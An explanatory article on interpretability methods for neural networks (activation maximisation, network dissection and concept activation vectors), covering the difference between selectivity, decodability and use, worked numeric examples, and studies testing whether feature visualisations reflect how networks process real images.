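# Linking human concepts to the units and layers of trained neural networks: activation maximisation, network dissection and concept activation vectors

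## Units, layers, concepts and what an explanation claims

Activation maximisation, network dissection and concept activation vectors are methods for linking human concepts, such as "stripes" or "wheel", to the inner parts of a trained neural network. They belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how models work in terms people can follow. Activation maximisation searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Network dissection compares the part's response with regions that people have labelled in photographs. A concept activation vector is derived from examples with and without the concept. Researchers developed all three methods on image classifiers and have since asked the same questions about transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

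### From a photograph to a point in a space

Suppose a network receives a photograph and returns a score for "cow". The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and a series of layers each compute new numbers from those of the layer before. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that photograph. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights using many photographs with known answers until the scores are mostly right. After that the weights stay fixed, so the same photograph always produces the same activations.

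Most of the classifiers in the founding studies were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole image and computes an activation at every position. The resulting grid, called an activation map, has high values wherever the pattern those weights detect occurs. A set of weights and its map together form a channel. A "unit" can be either a single neuron, which gives one number, or a channel, which gives a map. According to *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, early layers mostly contain units for edges and simple textures, and the last convolutional layers contain units for objects and their parts. Further layers then link these activations to the classes.

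Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced concept activation vectors, treat a layer as a function that turns an input x into a list f(x) of m activations, one for each neuron, or unit. These activations are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, so each photograph is a point and each unit is an axis. For a convolutional layer, the number of axes depends on whether each map is kept whole or averaged. Kim and colleagues put every position of every map in one list, so a layer of 512 channels with 14 by 14 maps has 100,352 axes. Keeping only the average of each map gives 512.

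A direction is a vector v in this space, and its response to an input is the weighted sum v · f(x) = v₁f₁(x) + … + vₘfₘ(x). If v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, the sum is the activation of one unit, so a unit is a special case of a direction. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described neurons in these terms and asked whether we should expect the axes to be easier to interpret than other directions. Their practical motive was that some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. One unit in their image classifier, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has units.

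A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer holds one list of activations for each token. A vision transformer does the same with square patches of an image. A point in activation space therefore represents one token or patch at one layer, whereas in a convolutional classifier it usually represents the whole image.

### Explaining a model that already exists

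An analyst can investigate how "cow" and "grass" are related in several ways. She can count how many of the cow photographs show a meadow before training a network. She can instead build a classifier whose reasoning anyone can read, such as a short list of rules about horns and hide. Or she can examine the activations of a trained network.

This division by stages goes back at least to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The tutorial sorted methods by whether they apply before, during or after model building. The first group contains visualisation and exploratory analysis of the data. The second contains models built from rules, typical cases or a small number of active factors. The third contains sensitivity analysis, simple models that mimic a complex one, and the investigation of hidden layers,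 including network dissection. Kim and Doshi-Velez added that the groups are neither exclusive nor complete.

The stages later became known as pre-model, in-model and post-model, the names used in *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). That survey distinguishes "post hoc" from "post-model". *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, defines post hoc interpretation as applying methods after training, and by that definition the two terms cover much the same techniques. For activation maximisation and related methods, "post-model" means that the method works on a trained network without retraining it or changing its design. The method may train a separate component, such as a small classifier that takes the activations as input, as long as the network's weights stay fixed.

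Kim and colleagues argued for explaining trained models on practical grounds, since replacing a model that already performs well with a simpler, readable one can be costly. They also noted that, while a rule list is its own explanation, an explanation added afterwards may not reflect what happens inside the network and needs separate evidence that it does.

### Fixing the concept

Kim and colleagues define such an explanation, which they call an interpretation, as a function from a space whose axes are the network's inputs and activations to a space whose axes are human concepts. They accept that the function may leave some of the network's states unexplained and will never cover every concept people have. To look for such a function, researchers must first define a concept such as "grass" in a form that a computer can compare with activations.

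Labels are the most explicit way to define a concept. Annotators mark the pixels that show grass in thousands of photographs, and those marks define the concept. Because the marks show where the concept appears in each image, an analyst can check whether a convolutional unit's activation map matches them. Labelling is slow, and a unit can only be named after a concept that someone has labelled, so no unit can be named "wet grass" if nobody used that label.

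Specifying a concept by examples takes less work. The analyst collects photographs with grass and a second set without it, and uses the difference between the sets in place of a definition. Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with about 30 images per concept from a search engine, and the images need not come from the network's training data. However, the pictures in a set have more in common than the collector intended. Thirty photographs of meadows also share daylight, a horizon and a lot of green, and the set alone doesn't determine which shared feature is the concept.

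A phrase such as "grass seen from close up" is open-ended and easy to read, but it does not specify exactly which inputs it applies to. A person or another model must decide that, and two readers may decide differently. A vague phrase can fit almost any unit. The same word can therefore stand for three different things in three studies, and one method may label a unit "grass" when another does not, without the results contradicting each other.

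### Responding to a concept, carrying it and relying on it

The search for the input that excites a unit has a precedent in neuroscience. Physiologists presented a series of stimuli to an animal while recording from a single cell in its visual system. They treated the cell's preferred stimulus, the one that produced the strongest response, as a clue to its function. According to Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cells that responded to faces at first seemed to explain how the brain represents objects. Neuroscientists then turned to the information that many cells carry jointly, and used lesions and electrical stimulation to find out which cells behaviour depends on. Hu and colleagues see research on image classifiers developing in a very similar way.

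Linking a concept to part of a network can involve three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Selectivity means that a unit or direction responds more strongly to the concept than to other things. Decodability means that a simple classifier, typically one that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of activations, can tell from a layer whether the concept is present. Use means that the network's output depends on the information the unit or direction carries.

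Two networks can give the same scores even if their units respond differently. In a hypothetical cow classifier, the last hidden layer has only two units. Unit A responds to cows, unit B responds to grass, and the cow score is 2A. A second classifier has units P = A + B and Q = A − B, and its score is P + Q. Since P + Q = 2A, the two networks give the same score to every photograph.

| Photograph | A | B | P | Q | Cow score |
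|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a meadow | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Cow on a beach | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Empty meadow | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the network with units A and B, unit B is selective for grass, and grass can be decoded from the layer by checking whether B exceeds 1. But the score does not depend on B, so setting B to zero on every photograph changes no score. In the network with units P and Q, no threshold on either unit separates the meadows from the beaches, but the value along the direction (P − Q)/2 is 3 on both meadows and 0 on both beaches. Grass is therefore perfectly decodable even though no unit is selective for it, and again the output does not depend on it.

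If the network with units A and B instead computes its score as 2A + B, the cow on the meadow gets 11, the cow on the beach still gets 8, and the empty meadow gets 3. This classifier relies on grass, but its hidden layer is unchanged. Every measurement of selectivity or decodability in that layer is therefore the same for both classifiers, even though only one uses grass.

Comparing activations with outputs across a collection of photographs also doesn't show whether the network relies on a concept. In a collection of 100 pictures, 45 might show cows on meadows, 5 cows on beaches, 5 empty meadows and 45 empty beaches. The score 2A ignores grass, but it averages 7.2 on pictures with grass and 0.8 on pictures without it, only because the cows are mostly on meadows. Testing whether the network relies on grass requires changing the grass, or the activations that represent it, while leaving the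 cow unchanged.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), which concerns tests of systems that infer the intentions of drones, states the gap between decodability and use as a formal proposition. A readout can recover a state M from a network's internal representation even when P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂)) for every pair of values. Here "do" means setting M to a value rather than just observing it. Grass in the first classifier is an example of such a state.

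The classifier is kept *simple* because a powerful enough one could recover the concept from the first layer by doing the recognition itself, since the pixels of a photograph already contain all the information about whether it shows grass. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information a state carries from the format it comes in. The signals that leave the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a linear classifier can read it off only after further processing. The paper also distinguishes what is useful for a task from what the system actually uses. For example, fine detail about the texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain and irrelevant to finding food, but become relevant when the rat wants to climb out. Similarly, information about grass in the cow classifier could serve a later network that sorts landscapes.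 The paper finds that disciplines disagree on whether an unused state should be called a "representation" at all, so the claim "the layer represents grass" is unclear until its author says which sense is meant.

Real systems show the same separations, including the one illustrated by units P and Q. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded from the population after the experimenters left out the individually selective neurons.

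Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a property can be decoded from a network that does not need it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. They then trained a small classifier to read tense from the networks' sentence vectors, using other sentences that varied in tense. For one type of network, the classifier reached 82.8 per cent accuracy, against 82.9 per cent when the network was trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same type of network started from random word vectors and was trained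 on the ordinary task, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Ravichander and colleagues inferred from the design of the task that tense was unnecessary, and did not alter any activations. Their result shows that a network may not need a property that can be read from it, but does not measure what each network did with tense.

Later work on language models repeats the warning. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a model may not rely on a concept that a classifier can decode from it, and that the classifier can score well by memorising individual words. Researchers guard against this by also training the classifier on random labels. They call the result its "selectivity", which confusingly gives the word a second meaning.

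Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both whether the count can be decoded from a token's activations and whether the network uses it, in a vision transformer that counts from one to ten black shapes on a grid. They trained linear classifiers to read the count from single tokens. They also copied a token's activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed to match. In the final layers, the classifiers read the count from tokens that covered shapes with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, the classifiers were much less accurate on these tokens, but copying one could change an answer of 1 to 2. For the special token from which the network takes its answer, accuracy passed 90 per cent by the middle layers, but copying the token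 affected the output only in the last layers.

The mismatch runs in both directions, and the second is more surprising. The evidence comes from one small network on artificial images, with 20 pairs of images for the copying test. Copying a token also moves all the information in it, so the middle-layer tokens may have changed the answer through something other than a stored count. Huang and Chang acknowledge that a causal test alone does not show whether a token passes on reliable task information or some intermediate signal.

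Intervening on a part of a network or a brain can test whether the system uses that part, but the rest of the system can adjust to the intervention. Hu and colleagues report that suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, whereas the birds recover from the deficits caused by a permanent lesion there. Similarly, when researchers switch off one component of a transformer, later components can partly compensate. The measured effect therefore depends on both the part and how the rest of the system responds, and even a large effect does not establish which operation the part performs.

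## Inputs synthesised to excite a unit

Activation maximisation provides evidence of a unit's selectivity, because the image it produces suggests what the unit responds to. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), a technical report that compared several ways of interpreting the upper layers of deep networks.

An alternative to synthesising an image is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the unit most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) list several drawbacks of this approach in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The collection may not contain the most informative image, and the nine that excite the unit most, a common choice, may show only one of several things it responds to. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it is also unclear whether the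 bird or the branch matters. A search that starts from noise adds only what raises the activation, so the resulting image should show the one that matters.

### Gradient ascent from noise

The method looks for x* = argmax a(x), where x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation on it and x* is the image with the highest activation. The usual procedure is gradient ascent. The computer starts from an image of random noise and calculates the gradient of a, which has one number for every pixel and colour. Each number gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose. The computer then moves the image a small distance in the direction of the gradient:

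xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∂a(xₜ)/∂x

The analyst chooses the step size η, and the computer repeats the step a set number of times or until the activation reaches a threshold. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes the method this way.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), and the unit computes a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Brighter pixels would increase a without limit, so the length of x is capped at 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from the image (1, 0), where a = 3, a step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling this to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), where a = 4.04. The next step raises a to 4.56, and the search converges to x* = (0.6, 0.8), where a = 5. This is the weight vector (3, 4) scaled to length 1, so the visualisation of a linear unit shows its weights.

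Now suppose the unit computes the larger of two sums, a(x) = max(3x₁ + 4x₂, −4.9x₁). The best image is still (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5. An analyst who sees only that image will miss the very different image (−1, 0), which reaches 4.9. Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. With small steps, half of the starting points on the circle of length 1 lead to (0.6, 0.8) and the other half to (−1, 0), so a few restarts would probably reveal both. Restarts help less in real networks. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often converge to similar results.

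### Choosing what to maximise

The function a can be any quantity the network computes from the image. For a convolutional layer, the analyst can maximise the activation at one position of a channel or over the whole channel. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximise a whole channel. Maximising the sum of a layer's squared activations produces DeepDream images, which exaggerate whatever the layer already responds to. For a direction v, the analyst maximises the response v · f(x).

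The target can also be a class, and the resulting image depends on whether the search maximises the class's score or its probability. A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then converts the scores s into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). With two classes, scores of 6 and 2 give the first class a probability of 98 per cent, but so do scores of 2 and −2. A search for a high probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other class. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the scores gave better-looking images. It gives the removal of evidence for other classes as the standard explanation, but also considers the possibility that softmax is simply harder to optimise.

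Nguyen and colleagues favour the second explanation. The gradient of a probability contains the probability as a factor. If noise gives each of 1,000 classes about the same probability, that factor is about 0.001 and the first steps are tiny. The gradient of the probability's logarithm does not have this factor, and searches that maximise the logarithm work well. Maximising a raw score can fail to show what is particular to a class. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" may excite the unit for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, just as strongly or more.

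### Why the plain search produces noise

On real networks, unrestricted gradient ascent usually produces an image full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that an image classifier labels "bell pepper", although people see nothing recognisable in it.

Part of the reason is the size of the search space. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a barely visible change to each value raises the activation by 0.001, and the effects add up, the changes together raise it by about 150. The resulting pattern need not appear in any photograph, and the objective does not keep the search close to photographs. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

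The architecture contributes too. Many convolutional networks shrink their maps from layer to layer by moving the weights two positions at a time or by pooling, which merges neighbouring values. Some pixels then have more paths to the unit than others, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern that each step adds to the image. The article describes this as an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

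### Remedies and what they add

Researchers therefore constrain the search to favour images that people can interpret. Each constraint adds assumptions about images, so the final image reflects those assumptions as well as the unit.

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty R(x), so that x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)], where λ sets the penalty's strength. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. Both suppress noise, but they also suppress real edges. Take a two-pixel edge detector, a(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂, again with the length of x at most 1. Its best image is (0.6, −0.8), one bright and one dark pixel, with an activation of 5. If the penalty is strong enough to make the two pixels equal, the best image is (−0.71, −0.71), a uniform patch with no edge and an activation of 0.71.

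Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. A fine pattern that works only in one exact position loses its effect after a small shift, so the search favours patterns that still work when moved. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. This method assumes that the unit tolerates such changes, but some units do not. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found features with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It reports one feature that responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner fits the network's grid of patches. Random shifts would work against that response.

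Fourier parameterisation uses a Fourier transform to express an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the search adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. With suitable scaling of the waves, coarse structure forms early and fine patterns form more slowly. Searching over waves instead of pixels does not move the maxima, but it may affect which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it does this or only speeds up the search. The paper's method also removes the correlation between colour channels, as measured in the training images, so natural colours in the result are weak evidence about the unit.

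Learned priors go furthest in making these images realistic. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator, a separate network G trained on photographs to turn a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code, h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)], so each step changes the image as a whole. Earlier methods scattered several pieces of bell pepper across one picture, which raised the question of whether the classifier had learned whole peppers or only local cues such as shiny green skin. A generator produces whole peppers, but this does not settle the question, because their wholeness may come from what the generator learned from photographs rather than from the classifier.

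Some evidence suggests that these visualisations reflect the classifier as well as the generator. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, then visualised its units with a generator trained on ordinary photographs. The visualisations had the swapped colours, so the generator did not override the classifier's colours. The result is weaker evidence about shape and layout, which a generator can influence much more.

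None of these remedies shows the second peak of a unit such as max(3x₁ + 4x₂, −4.9x₁). *Feature Visualization* addresses this by producing several images at once, with a diversity term that penalises similarity between them. The term compares the images by how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions, which describes texture and style. For one unit, this revealed several types of ball where the plain search had shown only one. The article reports that the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

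An essay published by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers also influence the images, because they keep a change to the procedure if the new images look more intelligible to them. The images are therefore selected for intelligibility as well as activation. Researchers have deliberately removed fine patterns, although these may excite a unit most. The essay concludes that readable visualisations cannot confirm that a network's units are readable. To test that hypothesis, researchers would have to fix the procedure before they saw the images.

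### Deeper networks and vision transformers

*Feature Visualization* gives a timeline of these techniques. Erhan and colleagues used hardly any regularisation in 2009. Total variation, blurring and random shifts followed in 2015, and generators in 2016. The article itself combined random transformations with the Fourier coordinates in 2017.

The combination did not work as well on later architectures. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to every class score of a vision transformer and averaged the frequency content of the resulting images. The images contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, which Fel and colleagues did not see with older convolutional networks. Adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

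Their own method, MACO, represents an image by its Fourier transform, in which each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its crests lie). MACO fixes each magnitude at its average over a set of natural images, and the search changes only the phases. This fits the finding in psychology that people recognise objects mainly from phase. The search has half as many values to adjust, needs no penalty weight λ and uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

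To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues produced images for 500 classes and gave them to six other classifiers. When the images were made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 64 to 96 per cent of MACO's images and 25 to 61 per cent of the 2017 method's. MACO's images were also statistically closer to photographs of the class. These results show that the images contain features that other networks, trained on similar photographs, associate with the class, but not that the images reveal how FlexiViT in particular recognises it.

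Making the images look more natural also lowers the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and the noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs. MACO's fixed magnitudes also limit the search. A unit that responds most strongly to a fine, regular grid needs an image with most of its energy at a few frequencies, which MACO cannot produce. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, for example one that exposes a misleading cue, may have to depart from the natural spectrum. Tests with people are needed to find out whether such images help them predict a network's behaviour.

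*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the judgement that reliance on tricks and difficulty with deeper networks had held the method back. Some recent work on vision transformers does not synthesise inputs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for example, interprets about 6,600 features from the real images and patches that excite them most. It also notes that vision transformers have noisy gradients, which hinder any search that follows them.

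### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one as the prior and replace maximisation with sampling. Their method draws images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, s(x) is the activation and β sets how much the activation counts. Images that are both natural and exciting come up often.

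Zhou and colleagues show that the older approach fits the same scheme. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) amounts to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty R acts as an unstated assumption about which images are likely. The most probable image can be unlike almost all images drawn from the distribution. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, although that sequence will almost certainly never occur.

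Sampling also covers both peaks of the unit that has two, whereas even a perfect maximiser would always return (0.6, 0.8). If all two-pixel images of length 1 are equally likely beforehand and β is 1, about 52 per cent of the samples fall on the side of (0.6, 0.8) and 48 per cent on the side of (−1, 0).

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with MACO on 100 features from DINOv3, a vision model, after adjusting each method so that its images reached similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common theme, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced the images. The average was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO. Because the features have no known correct description, the ratings measure clarity, not accuracy. A strong prior can make images clearer whatever the feature does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image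 prior may also hide evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural. Their method is slower than direct optimisation.

They compare it with DiffExplainer, a 2025 method that searches for a text prompt instead. A diffusion model turns the prompt into images, and the search adjusts the prompt until the images excite the target. This limits the result to what a prompt can convey, and many features correspond to visual details that are hard to put into words. DiffExplainer averaged 1.95 in the blinded test.

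*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses activation maximisation to visualise features inside diffusion models. Many of these models work on a compressed form of the image, called a latent, and behave differently at different stages of noise removal. The method therefore optimises the latent for one chosen stage, using noise that matches that stage. It starts from an image generated with the feature turned up, which it converts into a latent, rather than from random noise. This starting image already shows the feature's effect on generation, so some of what appears in the final image may come from the starting image rather than the optimisation.

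### Searching over text

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, which is possible for the pixels of an image but not for the words of a text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gradient ascent can adjust those numbers instead. The result usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens, so it corresponds to no text. Replacing each adjusted embedding with that of the nearest token gives a readable sequence, but the activation may drop.

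The search can instead move from one text to another by swapping tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of ten tokens has about 500,000 neighbours that differ in one place, out of roughly 10⁴⁷ possible texts. The gradient with respect to the embeddings gives a rough estimate of which swaps would raise the activation. The search tests the most promising swaps on the model, keeps the best and repeats. It can produce strings of unrelated tokens, the textual counterpart of high-frequency noise in images. A penalty on text to which a language model assigns low probability serves the same purpose as an image prior. The penalty raises the same doubt as a generator does for images, because a sentence's fluency and part of its content may come from the prior rather than the unit. For language models, researchers more often look at real passages that excite a unit, and *Interpreting vision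 transformers via residual replacement model* modelled its displays of images on this practice.

### Whether visualisations excite the same units as photographs

If a visualisation of the class "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), the network studied in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They used the 2017 paper's method to produce images for units in the last layer, where the correct concept is known because each unit stands for one class.

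For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images cause, then rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between visualisations and photographs of their class was close to 0, so an image synthesised for "cat" resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

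Geirhos and colleagues expect some difference in the earliest layers, because the synthesised images have unusual colours and textures, but they point out that the mismatch extends to layers whose units, according to earlier work, respond to parts of objects. They conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They tested only class units, in one network and with one visualisation method. The signal passes through fewer layers to reach a unit in an early layer, so it has fewer opportunities to take a different path. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the test as a necessary condition for new methods, but a method could pass it and still mislead.

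Someone with access to a model can alter it to produce misleading visualisations while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

### Why the extremes do not determine a function

Better regularisation might bring the paths closer together, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that a more basic difficulty would remain even if the search worked perfectly. They ask how well an analyst who has the images with the lowest and highest activation, and those two activation values, can predict the unit's activation on any other image.

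The activations of two simple functions on the interval from 0 to 1, which might be the brightness of a single pixel, illustrate the problem:

| x | x¹⁰ | 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions increase from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so a perfect search returns the same images and activations for both. At x = 0.5, however, one unit is almost inactive and the other is almost fully active.

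The theorem generalises this. An analyst who always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range, and no other rule for predicting activations from these extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For any such rule and any function of a given type, there is another function of that type with the same extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. This holds for arbitrary functions, for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that only increase. A second theorem shows that the extremes do not even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

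Knowing that a unit is linear can be enough to work out its response to every image, depending on which images the search may use. In the first two-pixel example, an analyst who knows this can use the result x* = (0.6, 0.8) with a = 5 to calculate the weights, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which determine all the unit's responses. Geirhos and colleagues instead limit each pixel to values between 0 and 1, and linearity is then not enough. The units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but on the image (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

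More information about the same unit also helps. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, an early page on the subject, shows each unit's optimal image and the changes to it that hardly affect the response. This would distinguish the two functions in the table, because just below x = 1 the first has a slope of 10 and the second is flat.

### Using visualisations to form hypotheses

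The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that some unit exists on which a given reading of the extremes fails, but not how often this happens in networks that people train in practice. In a conference summary of the work, Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploring and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also advise combining it with other methods, including real images from a dataset.

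*Feature Visualization* already worked this way. The plain search for one unit produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the authors revised their guess to the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the unit broadly supported the new guess, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The theorem assumes that the analyst sees only the extremes, but the authors also saw the unit's response to ordinary images.

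Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) proposed the best-known hypothesis of this kind in *Inceptionism*. The images they synthesised for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The regularisers of that time constrained local properties such as smoothness and colour and contained no information about arms, so the arm is good evidence about the classifier. It would be much weaker evidence if the images had come from a generator trained on photographs of people exercising. Even so, the images show only that an arm can raise the dumbbell score, not how the classifier treats a dumbbell without one.

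Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar case in which researchers ran the further test. They searched for images that would lead a captioning network to produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches and trees without any birds. The generator they had used might have caused the omission, so they took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly. When they removed the bird with an image editor, the caption still mentioned a bird.

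## Labelled images matched to single units

A visualisation shows what raises a unit's activation, but someone still has to name what it shows. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked paid workers to name units from real photographs. They studied two convolutional networks with the same architecture. One had learned to sort 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes, mainly objects and animals. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs from Places into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the regions that caused the activation, and wrote down what they had in common. The worker then marked the images that did not fit. Zhou and colleagues defined a unit's precision as the share of images that did fit, and kept the units with a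 precision above 75 per cent, which were about 60 per cent of each layer.

In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, although the network was trained only on scene labels. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The number of units that detected an object correlated more closely with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appears (0.54).

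### The algorithm

Asking workers about every unit is slow, and modern networks have many thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a labelled dataset and a score. Their dataset, Broden, merges five existing collections into more than 60,000 images with six kinds of label:

| Kind of label | Example | Number of labels | Average images per label |
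|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | street | 468 | 38 |
| Object | flower | 584 | 491 |
| Part | headboard | 234 | 854 |
| Material | metal | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | pink | 11 | 59,250 |

Scene and texture labels cover a whole image. The others mark individual pixels, and one pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Network dissection processes each unit k in five steps:

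1. Run the trained network on every image x and record the unit's activation map Aₖ(x).
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that the unit exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the maps.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between its positions, and mark every pixel where the result reaches Tₖ. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, Mₖ(x).
4. For every concept c, compare the masks with the pixels Lc(x) that carry the label, using the intersection over union (IoU): IoU = Σ|Mₖ(x) ∩ Lc(x)| / Σ|Mₖ(x) ∪ Lc(x)|. The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same kind as c.
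5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues then count the different concepts among a layer's detectors and call this the number of unique detectors. Six lamp detectors, for example, count as one.

The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, produces a 13 by 13 map for each unit. Sixty thousand images therefore give each unit about 10.1 million positions, and the threshold keeps about 51,000 of them. That is less than one position per image, so a selective unit's mask typically covers several positions in some photographs and none in most.

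### How much overlap a detector needs

The IoU depends on the sizes of both regions as well as on how many pixels they share:

| Mask (pixels) | Concept (pixels) | Shared | IoU | Share of mask on concept | Share of concept under mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 600 | 0.136 | 60% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 0.136 | 24% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 77 | 0.040 | 7.7% | 7.7% |

In the first row, the union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 600 = 4,400 pixels, so the IoU is 600/4,400 = 0.136. The second unit has the same IoU, although three quarters of its mask lies outside the concept. The third just passes as a detector with about 8 per cent of its mask on the concept. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) recommend reporting the IoU together with the quantities in the last two columns, which they call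 activation coverage and detection accuracy.

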